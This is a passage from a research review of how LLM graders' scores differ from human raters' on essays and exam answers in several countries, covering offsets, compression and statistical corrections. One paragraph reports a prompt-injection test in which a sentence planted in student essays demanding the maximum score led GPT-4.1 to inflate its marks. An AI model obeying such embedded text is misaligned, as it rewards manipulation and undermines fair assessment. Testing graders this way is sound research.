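| Academic vocabulary | 7.0–8.2 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

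The gap was widest on connectors, words such as "therefore" and "however" that link sentences. The models scored connectors 1.5 to 2.1 points below the average of the three people, and grammar 0.6 to 1.4 points below. GPT-4o and Gemini were almost as harsh on the flow of ideas as on connectors.

When Llama 3 answered all nine questions in one reply, it gave average scores of 7.8 for grammar and 5.2 for connectors, which was about 0.4 points more lenient than people on grammar and 2.3 points more severe on connectors. In the ELLIPSE essays, its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, was closest to people on cohesion and furthest from them on grammar and conventions. The two studies used different models, students and rubrics, so they don't show why the pattern reversed, but the reversal counts against any simple rule that LLMs grade linguistic correctness harshly and cohesion more leniently.

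### Testing the explanations

Models may score content leniently because they can recognise the outward signs of a good plot more easily than they can check whether the plot makes sense. Seßler and colleagues similarly argue that LLMs lack the deep understanding needed to follow a story's logic. None of the studies tested this explanation, for example by adding contradictions to a story and comparing how far teachers' and models' scores fell.

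The existing results fit it poorly. o1's largest offset was on headlines, which contain very little to verify, and its headline scores correlated at 0.70 with the teachers'. It seems to have distinguished better headlines from worse ones but scored all of them generously. On the graduate students' reviews, all three models scored content and clarity lower than people did.

The usual explanation for strict language scores is that models penalise every error, while people overlook errors that don't obscure the meaning. Kucia and colleagues interpret their grammar results this way, and Mathew and colleagues' reading of models' comments on American essays suggests the same. But in the German study, GPT-4o's spelling scores were level with teachers', and only o1 was strict. o1 may have noticed more of the mistakes because it reasons at length before it answers, but this is speculation.

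Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check on the link between errors and scores. When the models received a separate prompt for each criterion, their comments identified about three times as many problems as when they covered all the criteria at once (6.1 per comment instead of 2.1 for GPT-4o), yet each model's average score changed by less than a quarter of a point. This suggests that a model that lists more problems doesn't necessarily give a lower score, but it isn't decisive, because the models wrote each score before the accompanying comment. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would be to correct a known number of errors in an essay and have people and models score both versions.

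The other explanation is that teachers, unlike models, make allowances for a writer's age or level. Kucia and colleagues note that their prompts gave no information about the learners, which may have led the models to grade against the English of an ideal native speaker. But o1 was told that the German writers were 13 and still graded spelling strictly. Describing the expected standard didn't solve the problem either. Even with the ELLIPSE rubric's description of every score level, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 0.95 points too low.

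Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether this information changes a model's scores. Their normal prompt said that second-language writers wrote the reviews, and they reran GPT-4o without this and other background information. The two sets of scores had a QWK of 0.78, and 98% of scores differed by at most one point. The scores changed about as much when they reran the model with the full information and more randomness.

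Wang and colleagues don't report the average scores without the background information. A QWK of 0.78 is compatible with an average shift of up to about 0.75 points if the spread stayed the same, so the information may have made GPT-4o somewhat more lenient. But GPT-4o still scored connectors about two points lower than people did, even though the prompt said that the writers were using a second language.

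## National school-leaving exams in Finland and Estonia: scores close to the official ones

In two studies of national exams, LLM scores were much closer to people's than they were on the British assignments. In Finland, 75% of GPT-4o's scores for a geography question were within two points of the official ones, on a scale from 0 to 15. In Estonia, two of the five LLMs that scored ninth-graders' essays gave average scores within half a point of the human average, out of a maximum of 27. But GPT-4o graded most of the Finnish students leniently, and another LLM scored Estonian twelfth-graders almost five points too high.

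### One geography question in Finland

*Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2026) used all 1,016 Finnish-language answers to one question in the autumn 2023 matriculation exam, which students take at the end of upper secondary school. Students had to describe three types of rainfall and say where they occur. Each type was worth five points: one for its name, up to three for explaining how it forms and one for a suitable area. Teachers mark the answers first, and then examiners called censors decide the official score.

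GPT-4o received the official marking guidelines and, for each answer, the five most relevant passages that a search program found in the grading material. It scored every answer five times, and the researchers used the most frequent score. These scores correlated at 0.87 with the official ones, and only 3% differed from them by five or more points. GPT-4o scored 53.9% of the answers higher than the censors did and 23.3% lower.

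The study doesn't report the average signed difference, but it can be estimated because the study gives, for each official score, the average size of the differences and the shares of answers GPT-4o scored higher and lower. For example, GPT-4o gave no answer with an official 6 a lower score, so the average difference of 2.30 points there is entirely due to leniency. Where GPT-4o scored some answers too high and others too low, and the figures don't show how much of the difference was in each direction, the estimates below assume that the upward and downward differences were equally large on average.

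| Official score | Answers | GPT-4o higher | GPT-4o lower | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 59 | 17% | 3% | +0.4 |
| 2–5 | 107 | 73% | 10% | +1.3 |
| 6–9 | 317 | 79% | 7% | +1.7 |
| 10–12 | 309 | 57% | 21% | +0.7 |
| 13–15 | 224 | 14% | 61% | −1.1 |
| All | 1,016 | 54% | 23% | +0.7 |

Without that assumption, the overall offset could be anywhere from about +0.1 to +0.9 points, so GPT-4o was lenient on average either way. The official scores have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations is about 0.6 points, and GPT-4o's offset was probably just over that.

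Regression to the mean explains only part of the pattern. A second examiner with the same average as the censors and a correlation of 0.7 with their scores would grade answers with an official 6 about one point higher, not the observed 2.3. Of the 41 answers with an official 0, GPT-4o also gave 36 a 0. It was most generous to answers that were partly right.

The exam board converts points to final grades based on how all the students did, so shifting everyone's score by the same amount wouldn't affect the grades. GPT-4o's scoring would still affect them, because it raised the scores of middling answers and lowered those of the best. Students also choose which questions to answer, so leniency on one question would favour those who chose it.

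### How a two-point band hides an offset

Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra treat a difference of up to two points as normal variation between examiners. That may be reasonable for a single answer, but it can hide a shift that affects every answer. If a machine gives five answers one point too many each, every difference counts as normal, but the total is five points too high.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
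|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| Machine score | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

This machine's five scores are all within two points of the official ones, although none is correct. Their correlation with the official scores is 1 and their average distance from them is 1 point, compared with 0.87 and 1.63 points for GPT-4o. The machine therefore looks better than GPT-4o on all three measures, even though its offset is probably larger. A machine that took two points off every answer would also have all its scores within two points of the official ones.

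Human experts also came within two points of the official score more often than GPT-4o did. Jauhiainen, Garagorry Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in assessing written responses of geography exams*, had two geography experts and four LLMs re-mark 18 of the same answers, six each with official scores of 5, 10 and 15. One expert came within two points on 89% of the answers, the other on 83%, and GPT-4o on 50%. These percentages are rough because there were so few answers.

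The experts were slightly stricter than the official examiners, while all four LLMs were more lenient.

| Grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official score | 10.0 |
| First expert | 9.7 |
| Second expert | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3 |
| Cohere Command R | 12.7 |

GPT-4o's offset is thus +0.7 against the official scores but +1.7 against the second expert's.

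### What translation into English changed

The 85% figure after translation is less impressive than it looks, because Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra re-scored in English only the 254 answers on which GPT-4o had been off by at least three points. They kept the scores from the Finnish versions of the other 762, so the share within two points could not fall.

Some of the 254 scores would probably have moved closer to the official ones on any second attempt, even without translation. When the researchers used five attempts in Finnish instead of one, 18% of all scores moved closer and 12% moved further away.

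In the smaller study, the LLMs re-scored every answer in English translation. The share of GPT-4o's scores within two points of the official ones fell from 50% to 44%, a difference of one answer. Claude's share fell from 67% to 50%, and Llama's rose from 39% to 67%. Translation may help some models, but these studies don't show that it made GPT-4o more accurate overall.

### Essays by two Estonian year groups

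Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, used essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's new computer-based exams. The sample has 781 essays of about 200 words by ninth-graders and 764 essays of about 400 words by twelfth-graders. Two people scored each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories, for a maximum total of 27. The human reference score is the average of their scores.

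The LLMs scored each category in a separate request, using the official rubric but no scored examples. The last column of the table shows how often an LLM's total fell within the human range, which runs from the sum of the lower human scores in each category to the sum of the higher scores.

| Year group and model | Offset | Average error | Within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
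| Grade 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Grade 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Grade 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Grade 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Grade 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Grade 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| Grade 12, GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

GPT-4.1's offset of +4.68 points is 17% of the scale, though Karjus and colleagues call all these offsets relatively small. Its average error in either direction was only slightly larger, at 4.97 points, so about 97% of its total error came from scoring too high. The offset is easy to miss in the category scores because it averages only about half a point in each of the nine categories. Telling GPT-4.1 to be less lenient lowered its average score by only 0.4 points.

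Compared with people, both models that scored the two year groups were about three points more lenient in grade 12 than in grade 9. The human average fell from 16.1 in grade 9 to 13.9 in grade 12, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 15.0 to 15.7 and GPT-4.1's from 17.8 to 18.6. The grade 12 rubric is stricter. For instance, it requires examples from two sources instead of one and allows fewer mistakes. People may have raised their standards more than the models did. The prompts don't explain the change, because the grade 9 prompt was the one that told models not to be too harsh about spelling and punctuation.

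In Estonia's existing twelfth-grade exam, two people score each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues suggest that an LLM could replace one of the two scorers, with a person resolving large disagreements. If the limit is 30% of the scale, or about 8 points out of 27, GPT-4.1's typical leniency wouldn't trigger a review, but averaging its score with a person's would still raise the result by about 2.3 points.

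### Human disagreement as a yardstick

Karjus and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' scores always stayed within the human range, but their table shows that this was true for only 36% to 68% of the essays. The range is also wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. If one rater gives 3 and 1 in two categories and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6.

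Their other comparison is too strict. They compare the LLMs' errors in each category with each rater's average distance from the two raters' mean. But each rater's own score is part of that mean, which makes the distance smaller. If raters' errors are independent and equally large, a third rater's typical distance from the mean would be √3, or about 1.7, times that of the first two. An LLM could therefore look worse than the raters in this comparison and still be as accurate as another trained rater.

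Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, ask instead whether LLMs agree with examiners as closely as two examiners agree with each other. They used 32,534 answers from mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that British students take at about 16, and found that the models overwhelmingly agreed well with the examiners' consensus. Models can agree well with examiners and still give consistently higher or lower marks, as the five-answer example shows.

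The human scores in Estonia contain a good deal of error too. In the official twelfth-grade exam, 5.5% of the essays needed a third rater in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Only 165 students appealed over the two years, but more than half of them got a higher score.

### Where trained scorers did better

Karjus and colleagues also trained regression models for the five language and layout categories. These models used up to 108 features, including word variety, sentence length and the number of corrections that automatic spelling and grammar tools made. The researchers tested them by cross-validation, training a model on nine-tenths of the essays, testing it on the rest and repeating this until every essay had been used for testing.

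The trained scorers were clearly more accurate than the LLMs on punctuation, on spelling and word forms, and on structure and formatting. The two were closer in accuracy on vocabulary and syntax. Only the LLMs scored the four content categories, which include argument and use of sources.

The trained scorers did better partly because they could predict any decimal, while the LLMs had to choose a whole number. If the two raters gave a 1 and a 2, their average was 1.5, so any score an LLM chose was off by at least half a point. The researchers also picked the best settings using the test essays, which makes the trained scorers look slightly better than they would on new essays.

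The study reports how large the trained scorers' errors were, but not whether their scores were too high or too low on average. For syntax in both year groups, the best scorer was a linear model fitted by least squares, so its average error should be close to zero on similar essays. The punctuation and spelling scorers used support vector regression, which penalises large errors less than least squares. Their predictions can be closer to the median than the mean, so they may have scored slightly too high or too low on average.

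Instructions written into an essay could also make LLMs extremely lenient. When Karjus and colleagues added a sentence demanding the maximum score to 100 ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 raised its totals by 6.4 points on average and by as many as 16. The trained scorers only measure features of the text, so they can't follow such an instruction.

### Why the scores came so close

The Finnish question was relatively easy to mark because it asked students to recall textbook material, and the guidelines listed 24 keywords that indicated a correct answer. The number of different keywords in an answer correlated at 0.83 with the official score, so a program that only counted them would have ranked the answers almost as well as GPT-4o did.

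Keywords can also mislead a grader. In one of the 18 re-marked answers, the student used nine of the keywords, many of them incorrectly. The official score and both experts' scores were 5, while the LLMs gave it 7, 9, 9 and 13. In the full set, GPT-4o missed incorrect uses of keywords in 1.8% of the answers and overlooked understanding expressed with few keywords in 1.6%. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so they don't explain GPT-4o's overall leniency.

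Detailed marking instructions may have helped, but they didn't ensure that average scores matched the official ones. The four LLMs in the smaller Finnish study used the same guidelines, but their averages ranged from 10.6 to 12.7. With the same Estonian rubric, the grade 9 offsets ranged from −3.66 to +1.71. The small offsets therefore depended partly on which model the researchers used.

The retrieved textbook passages may also have improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but the Finnish researchers didn't test the model without them. Scoring each answer five times instead of once made little difference. It raised the share of scores within two points of the official ones from 71.6% to 75.0% and lowered the share that were too high from 56.5% to 53.9%.

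Experienced examiners and repeated checks reduce random error in the official scores, which makes it easier for an accurate machine to agree with them. They don't make the machine's average match the examiners' average, and they don't determine how strict the examiners should be. The two Finnish experts followed the official guidelines and still averaged 0.3 and 1.0 points below the official scores.

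## What explains higher or lower scores across the cases

The table shows the offset in each of the main cases as a percentage of the distance from the lowest to the highest possible score, because the scales differ. Where a study tested several models or conditions, the table gives a range. The spread is the standard deviation of the machine scores as a percentage of the standard deviation of the human scores. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

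| Study and responses | LLM graders | Human reference | Offset | Spread | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, teachers' comments on lessons | GPT-4 | Three raters | About +12% and +47% | – | About −1% and −9% |
| Pan and Nehm, explanations of evolution | GPT-4o | Agreed expert scores | −1% or +2% on sound ideas; 6% too many misconceptions | – | EvoGrader, with far fewer errors |
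| Kundu and Barbosa, American school essays | ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 2 | Two raters | −50% to −13% | 67% and 79% on one task | – |
| Rangel and Davalos, American school essays | 18 open-weight models | ASAP 2.0 scores | −10% to +6% | 62% (median model) | Better agreement, offset unknown |
| Sunkavalli, American school essays | 11 models | Average of two raters | −42% to −1% | – | – |
| Sunkavalli, Brazilian practice essays | 12 models | Practice-site marks | −19% to +3% | About 50% to 100% | – |
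| Jiao and colleagues, learners of Chinese | Ten models | Two certified raters | −20% to −2% | – | – |
| Kucia and colleagues, learners of English | Five open-weight models | Scores in two public collections | −39% to −5% | – | – |
| Seßler and colleagues, German stories | Five models | Average of three to seven teachers | −2% to +19% | – | – |
| Kay and colleagues, British bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 | One marker | −4% to +7% | 28% to 76% | – |
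| Corsi and colleagues, British psychology work | Three models | One moderated mark | −4% to −1% | 46% to 83% | – |
| Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, Finnish geography answers | GPT-4o | Official exam score | About +5% | – | – |
| Karjus and colleagues, Estonian grade 9 essays | Five models | Average of two raters | −14% to +6% | – | More accurate on spelling and punctuation |
| Karjus and colleagues, Estonian grade 12 essays | Two models | Average of two raters | +6% to +17% | – | More accurate on spelling and punctuation |

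The British shifts are larger than they look as percentages, because university markers use only a small part of the 0-to-100 scale. On the bioscience essays, seven marks was more than one standard deviation of the human marks.

### Compression and the level of the class

The British psychology marks show how much the offset of a compressed grader can depend on who wrote the work. The three models' combined marks averaged 60.9 and the human marks about 63.5, and for each extra human mark the machine mark rose by only 0.27. The line through these figures is

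machine mark = 60.9 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

Model and human marks are equal at about 60. The models mark higher than people below that point and lower above it, and the gap grows by 0.73 marks for every mark of distance from 60. A class that people gave an average of 55 would average about 3.6 marks higher under the models, and a class with an average of 70 about 7.3 marks lower. Two universities using the same model and prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it is lenient.

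These classes are hypothetical, and the real shifts would probably be smaller. The slope of 0.27 comes from individual assignments, and error in their human marks flattens it. Most of that error cancels out in a class average. If two markers' marks correlate at 0.72, which is one published estimate for university examinations, the slope against true quality would be 0.27/0.72, or about 0.38, and the offsets for the two classes would be about +2.7 and −6.7.

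The seven essay topics in Rangel and Davalos's sample allow a rough check. Across individual essays, the median model's score rose by about 0.33 points for each one-point rise in the human score (its relative spread of 0.62 times its correlation of 0.53). Across topics, its average score rose by about 0.54 points for each one-point rise in the human average. Topic averages should follow human scores more closely than single essays do, but they still rose only about half as much as the human averages. Three topics had almost the same human average, between 3.04 and 3.06, but offsets of 0.00, −0.07 and −0.24. The human average can't explain that difference, although chance might explain some of it.

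In Estonia, the models were about three points more lenient in grade 12 than in grade 9, and compression could explain most of that difference. The human average fell by 2.2 points, so a model that gave both groups the same average would have been 2.2 points more lenient in grade 12. Compression doesn't explain the rest, because the models' own averages rose.

Some LLMs spread their scores more widely than human raters do. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, by Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), covers one of the email tasks that the 30 learners of Chinese completed. Scores from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that task had standard deviations of 1.23 to 1.38, compared with 1.11 and 1.17 for the two human raters. Gemini 1.5's scores were closer together than the human raters', with a standard deviation of 0.67.

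All twelve models in the Brazilian test scored the same 977 essays, but their averages differed by up to 219 points. The level of the class cannot explain that difference, because it was the same for every model.

### A standard of the model's own

A trained scorer learns from human scores how good an essay must be to earn a 3, while an LLM grader has to infer this from a few sentences of rubric. The cases fit well with the idea that each LLM ends up with its own standard. If so, the gap between LLM and human scores should differ between models on the same work and change with the version and the prompt, while the gap for trained scorers should stay near zero on familiar material.

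A model's severity seems fairly steady as long as the exam and the rubric stay the same. In Sunkavalli's analysis of the Brazilian essays, the part of a model's severity that varied across the eight essay topics had a standard deviation of only about 16 points, compared with 64 for general severity. But a model's severity on the Brazilian exam did little to predict its severity on the American essays.

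One model's offset can change even on similar work, as GPT-4o's did on the PERSUADE essays. The ETS researchers found it 0.9 points too harsh. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, had it score 235 essays from the same collection. Its average error in either direction was 12% of the scale, or about 0.6 points. An offset can't be larger than the average error, so GPT-4o was at most 0.6 points too harsh in this study. The prompt, the choice of essays or a change in the model could explain the difference. In the same study, a prompt that software had tuned on artificial essays raised GPT-4o's average error to 33% of the scale.

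The models do not share a common grading standard. Rangel and Davalos found a median QWK of 0.53 between pairs of open-weight models, barely above the 0.48 between models and people. The median was 0.63 for models from the same family. The models that agreed best with people also agreed best with one another, but even the top two, GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4-31B, had offsets in opposite directions (+0.10 and −0.09).

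This account explains why offsets vary but not why they would lean one way. If a model's standard were as likely to be above the human one as below it, the chance of all eleven of Sunkavalli's models being harsh on a given American task would be about 1 in 2,000. They were harsh on all four. Several of the models share a developer, so the true chance is higher, but something in common probably made them all harsh. It could be the prompt or generous human raters rather than a property of LLMs in general. Six of Rangel and Davalos's 18 models were lenient with other essays and another prompt.

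### Loose and literal reading of the criteria

A grader that reads a criterion loosely accepts a mention of the right topic as proof of understanding, which should raise scores. A grader that reads it literally should give lower scores, because it holds an eighth-grader to the full meaning of "outstanding critical thinking", while human raters have learned from sample essays how much is enough. Together, these two readings can explain any difference between model and human scores after the fact, so the idea is useful only if we can predict which reading to expect.

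One plausible rule is that LLMs read loosely when they check an answer for particular points and literally when they place a whole essay on a scale. The first half fits many of the cases. GPT-4 credited nearly every comment on how a teacher responded to students, and GPT-4o was most lenient with Finnish answers that were partly right. GPT-4o also found too many misconceptions on the evolution test. This result is the most telling because a model that was only lenient would have overlooked misconceptions, while one that accepts weak evidence would report too many ideas, whether correct or mistaken. The rule has exceptions, since GPT-4o missed heritability more often than it wrongly credited it, and the Qianwen model graded short science answers severely.

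Pan and Nehm attribute part of the difficulty to the language of evolutionary biology. Scientists have argued for half a century about whether goal-directed phrases belong in biology textbooks, and journals use terms such as "evolutionary pressures" without defining them. A model trained on such texts has little basis for deciding whether a student who writes that a plant "needed" a chemical holds a misconception or is using shorthand. But ambiguity alone should cause both kinds of error about equally, and GPT-4o wrongly reported this misconception about two and a half times as often as it missed it. Ambiguous language may explain where the errors occurred, but the excess of false reports may come from GPT-4o accepting weak evidence of the misconception.

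The second half of the rule fits the results less well. Most of the essay offsets are negative, but models were lenient on the German stories and the Estonian grade 12 essays. In Kucia and colleagues' comparison of prompts, all five models also graded the American school essays more harshly without the rubric. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are harsh because they take the rubric's wording literally, since removing the rubric should then have made them more lenient.

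### Comparing the reasons that graders give

Graders' written reasons seem a more direct way to learn how they interpret the criteria. Hua and colleagues compared the reasons seven LLMs and one of the human raters gave for their scores on the 30 Chinese emails. They used a language model to turn each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows each model's average score relative to the two raters', on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average similarity of its reasons to rater 1's.

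| Model | Offset from rater 1 | Offset from rater 2 | Similarity, same score | Similarity, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.60 | −0.94 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | +0.20 | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | +0.04 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −0.13 | −0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | −0.63 | −0.97 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
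| Gemini 2.0 | −0.40 | −0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

For six of the seven models that Hua and colleagues tested, the model's reasons were more similar to the rater's when their scores were a point apart than when they matched, though the difference is tiny for GPT-4o and o1. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the reasons were consistently more similar when the scores matched. (Gemini 2.0's figure for scores a point apart comes from a single email, and the published counts for that model cover only 15 of the 30 emails.) Similar reasons also did not go with similar severity. When the scores matched, o1's reasons were the closest to the rater's, yet it was the harshest of the seven models. GPT-4o's average score was almost the same as the rater's, but its reasons were much less similar.

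The method may be too imprecise to show differences in severity. Before the comparison, the researchers deleted every non-English character, including any Chinese that a grader had quoted as evidence. The remaining text is largely the vocabulary of the rubric, which a strict and a lenient grader would both use. "Some errors, but the meaning is clear" could accompany a 3 from one grader and a 4 from another. Counting the faults that each grader mentions, as Guo did with reviews of research papers, is a better measure of severity.

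### Length, grammar and style

If people give credit for something that a model ignores, the model will look harsh on work that has a lot of it. Essay length is the obvious candidate, but Rangel and Davalos's models could look harsh on long essays just because their scores agree weakly with people's. The differences between topics provide another check.

| Topic | Average human score | Median length, words | Human scores' correlation with length | Median model's correlation with length | Offset, median model |
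|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing Cowboys | 2.52 | 296 | 0.58 | 0.33 | +0.11 |
| Exploring Venus | 2.72 | 317 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Face on Mars | 3.04 | 333 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Facial action coding | 3.04 | 352 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Electoral College | 3.06 | 370 | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Driverless cars | 3.23 | 380 | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| Car-free cities | 2.92 | 436 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.12 |

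In the first six rows, the models grade more harshly almost steadily as the essays get longer. The essays on car-free cities were the longest, but the models graded them leniently. On that topic, human scores were less closely tied to length than on most other topics, and the models' scores were more closely tied to it. So a model may look harsh on long essays mainly where people reward length. But the table contains only seven topics, and setting one aside after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

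An experiment that changes only the length or spelling of an answer gives better evidence. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* with 545 answers to a test of skills such as teamwork, in which students say how they would handle a difficult situation. An LLM looks for relevant features in each answer, and a regression model fitted to human ratings turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The table shows how the average score changed.

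| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added that restates the situation (77% longer) | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 |

Spelling hardly mattered until the text was close to unreadable, and padding did not raise scores. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier trained scorer, which gave an average of 0.93 more points on a 1-to-6 scale when researchers repeated the whole answer. A scorer trained on human scores can be very lenient towards padding if it has learned that long answers tend to be good.

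The experiment shows that an LLM can disregard length and spelling when the criteria exclude them, but not that it will weigh them as people do when it has to grade writing. Walsh and Ivan's system deliberately gives no credit for writing quality, and its last step is trained. The result counts against the idea that LLMs inevitably penalise misspelled work, which would otherwise be a natural explanation for why they grade second-language writers harshly.

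### Agreeableness

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer pleasant replies to blunt ones. A model trained this way might also grade generously. If so, offsets should be positive on most kinds of work and largest on weak answers, where an accurate score is least welcome.

This idea has two serious problems as a general explanation. Most of the offsets in the first table are negative, and severity varies between versions of the same model. On the Brazilian essays, one update made Claude Sonnet more lenient and the next made it much harsher, although all three versions are chat models from the same developer.

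Results on very poor answers are mixed. GPT-4o gave a 0 to most of the Finnish answers that officially scored 0. In Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 gave worthless answers far more credit on the question about anaemia than on the one about smoking. A general tendency to please should have affected both questions. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions, their system penalised the answers heavily, but the system's last step was trained, so this is weaker evidence about prompted models.

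Agreeableness could also mean a tendency to answer yes to the question, rather than leniency toward the student. Pan and Nehm asked GPT-4o about one idea at a time, so this tendency would lead it to report both sound ideas and misconceptions that weren't there. Most of GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation, but they also fit a tendency to accept weak evidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking whether the idea is absent. A model that tends to answer yes would then miss ideas that are there, while one that accepts weak evidence would still find too many.

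Telling a model what kind of grader to be had limited effect in these studies. Telling GPT-4.1 to be less lenient removed little of its offset on the Estonian grade 12 essays. Rangel and Davalos gave all their models the role of expert essay rater, yet some graded harshly and others leniently. The most direct test of whether training on people's preferences makes graders lenient would be to have the same model score the same student work before and after that training. None of the studies in the table did this, so they provide no direct evidence of such an effect.

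### Whose scores the machine is compared with

Random error in human scores causes regression to the mean, but it can't create an average offset between model and human scores across an unselected set of essays. If the human graders are consistently strict or generous, however, the offset shifts by the full amount of their bias.

Whether a model looks lenient or severe can depend on whose marks it is compared with. On the Chinese emails, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were slightly more lenient than rater 1 and slightly more severe than rater 2. The two raters' averages differed by 0.34 points, or 6% of the scale. In Finland, one of the experts who re-marked geography answers averaged 7% of the scale below the official scores. GPT-4o's result in Finland and most of the open-weight models' results on ASAP 2.0 show offsets no larger than that, so they may depend on who did the marking.

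The larger offsets must have another cause. Sunkavalli set a hypothetical pass mark of 4 out of 6 on one of the American tasks and treated the second rater's decisions as correct. By that standard, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

How accurate a grader looks also depends on whom it is compared with. In a study by Dev and colleagues, three administrative assistants with no special expertise in writing scored 141 PERSUADE essays after a short training exercise. Their scores differed from the expert scores by an average of about 13% of the scale. GPT-4.1 was closer, at about 10% on the same essays. These figures don't show whether the scores were too high or too low, so a grader could be closer to the experts than the assistants were and still be consistently harsh.

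### Why a trained scorer can look strict

A trained scorer that must choose between yes and no can be biased even on the kind of answers it learned from. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a certain idea and a classifier can distinguish only three kinds of wording.

| Wording | Answers | Answers that contain the idea | Probability | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 45 | 90% | 1 |
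| Vague | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0 |
| Unrelated | 800 | 10 | About 1% | 0 |

The classifier has learned the probabilities perfectly. If it reported them as scores, they would add up to 100, the same as the human total, and the offset would be zero. But it gives each answer the more probable score, so it credits only the 50 clearly worded answers, half as many as people credit. It makes 60 mistakes, 55 of which are ideas it missed. Crediting the vague answers as well would raise the total to 120 mistakes, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would keep the strict version.

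The bias is against whichever label is rarer. If 90% of the answers contained the idea, the same procedure would tend to credit too many answers with it. Missing a rare misconception benefits the student. EvoGrader's results on the question about orchid leaves fit this pattern: it found fewer sound ideas and fewer misconceptions than people did.

An LLM grader without scored examples has no information about how common an idea is. In Pan and Nehm's study, Gemma 2 marked one misconception as present far more often than the experts did. A classifier trained on the experts' scores would have learned to require much stronger evidence before marking it.

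Rare labels probably don't explain why the trained scorer was the strictest grader of teachers' comments. Yang and colleagues don't report how many comments earned credit, but neither score was rare in the earlier analysis of the same test. Any bias from label frequency should therefore be small, and it could go either way. Trained classifiers also aren't always strict on new material. Across Wiser and colleagues' two questions, EvoGrader credited more sound ideas than people did.

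## How far human-scored samples can correct the shift

If teachers score some of the essays that an LLM has graded, a school can use the differences to correct its scores on the rest. On the Brazilian essays, a sample of 100 was enough to remove most of a model's average harshness. Errors on individual essays stayed large, because the simplest corrections can't change a model's ranking of the essays.

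### Four kinds of correction

Every correction starts from a calibration sample, a set of essays with both a human and a machine score. In the formulas below, m is the machine score to correct, H and M are the human and machine means in the sample, S(H) and S(M) are the standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The simplest correction adds a constant:

corrected score = m + (H − M)

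Shifting all of a model's marks by a constant estimated from a human-scored sample removes the average offset but doesn't correct compression, where the model's marks span a narrower range than human marks. If a model compresses its marks, the constant also suits only classes of about the same level as the sample.

Rescaling also changes the spread. One version is the least-squares line that many trained scorers use:

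corrected score = H + r × (S(H)/S(M)) × (m − M)

Dropping r from this formula gives the corrected scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores:

corrected score = H + (S(H)/S(M)) × (m − M)

Matching the whole distribution goes further. A machine score higher than 80% of the machine's scores becomes the human score at the same position among the human scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gives a version of this formula:

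corrected score = F(H)⁻¹(F(M)(m))

F(M) converts a machine score to its percentile in the sample, and F(H)⁻¹ gives the human score at that percentile. This can correct uneven compression, such as when a model bunches only its highest scores together.

Cut-points turn a continuous score s into a whole-number grade. On a scale from 1 to 6 there are five of them:

corrected score = 1 + (number of cut-points that s exceeds)

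Human-scored samples can correct a model that sets the boundary between two grades in the wrong place, for instance by giving a 4 to work that people would score 5.

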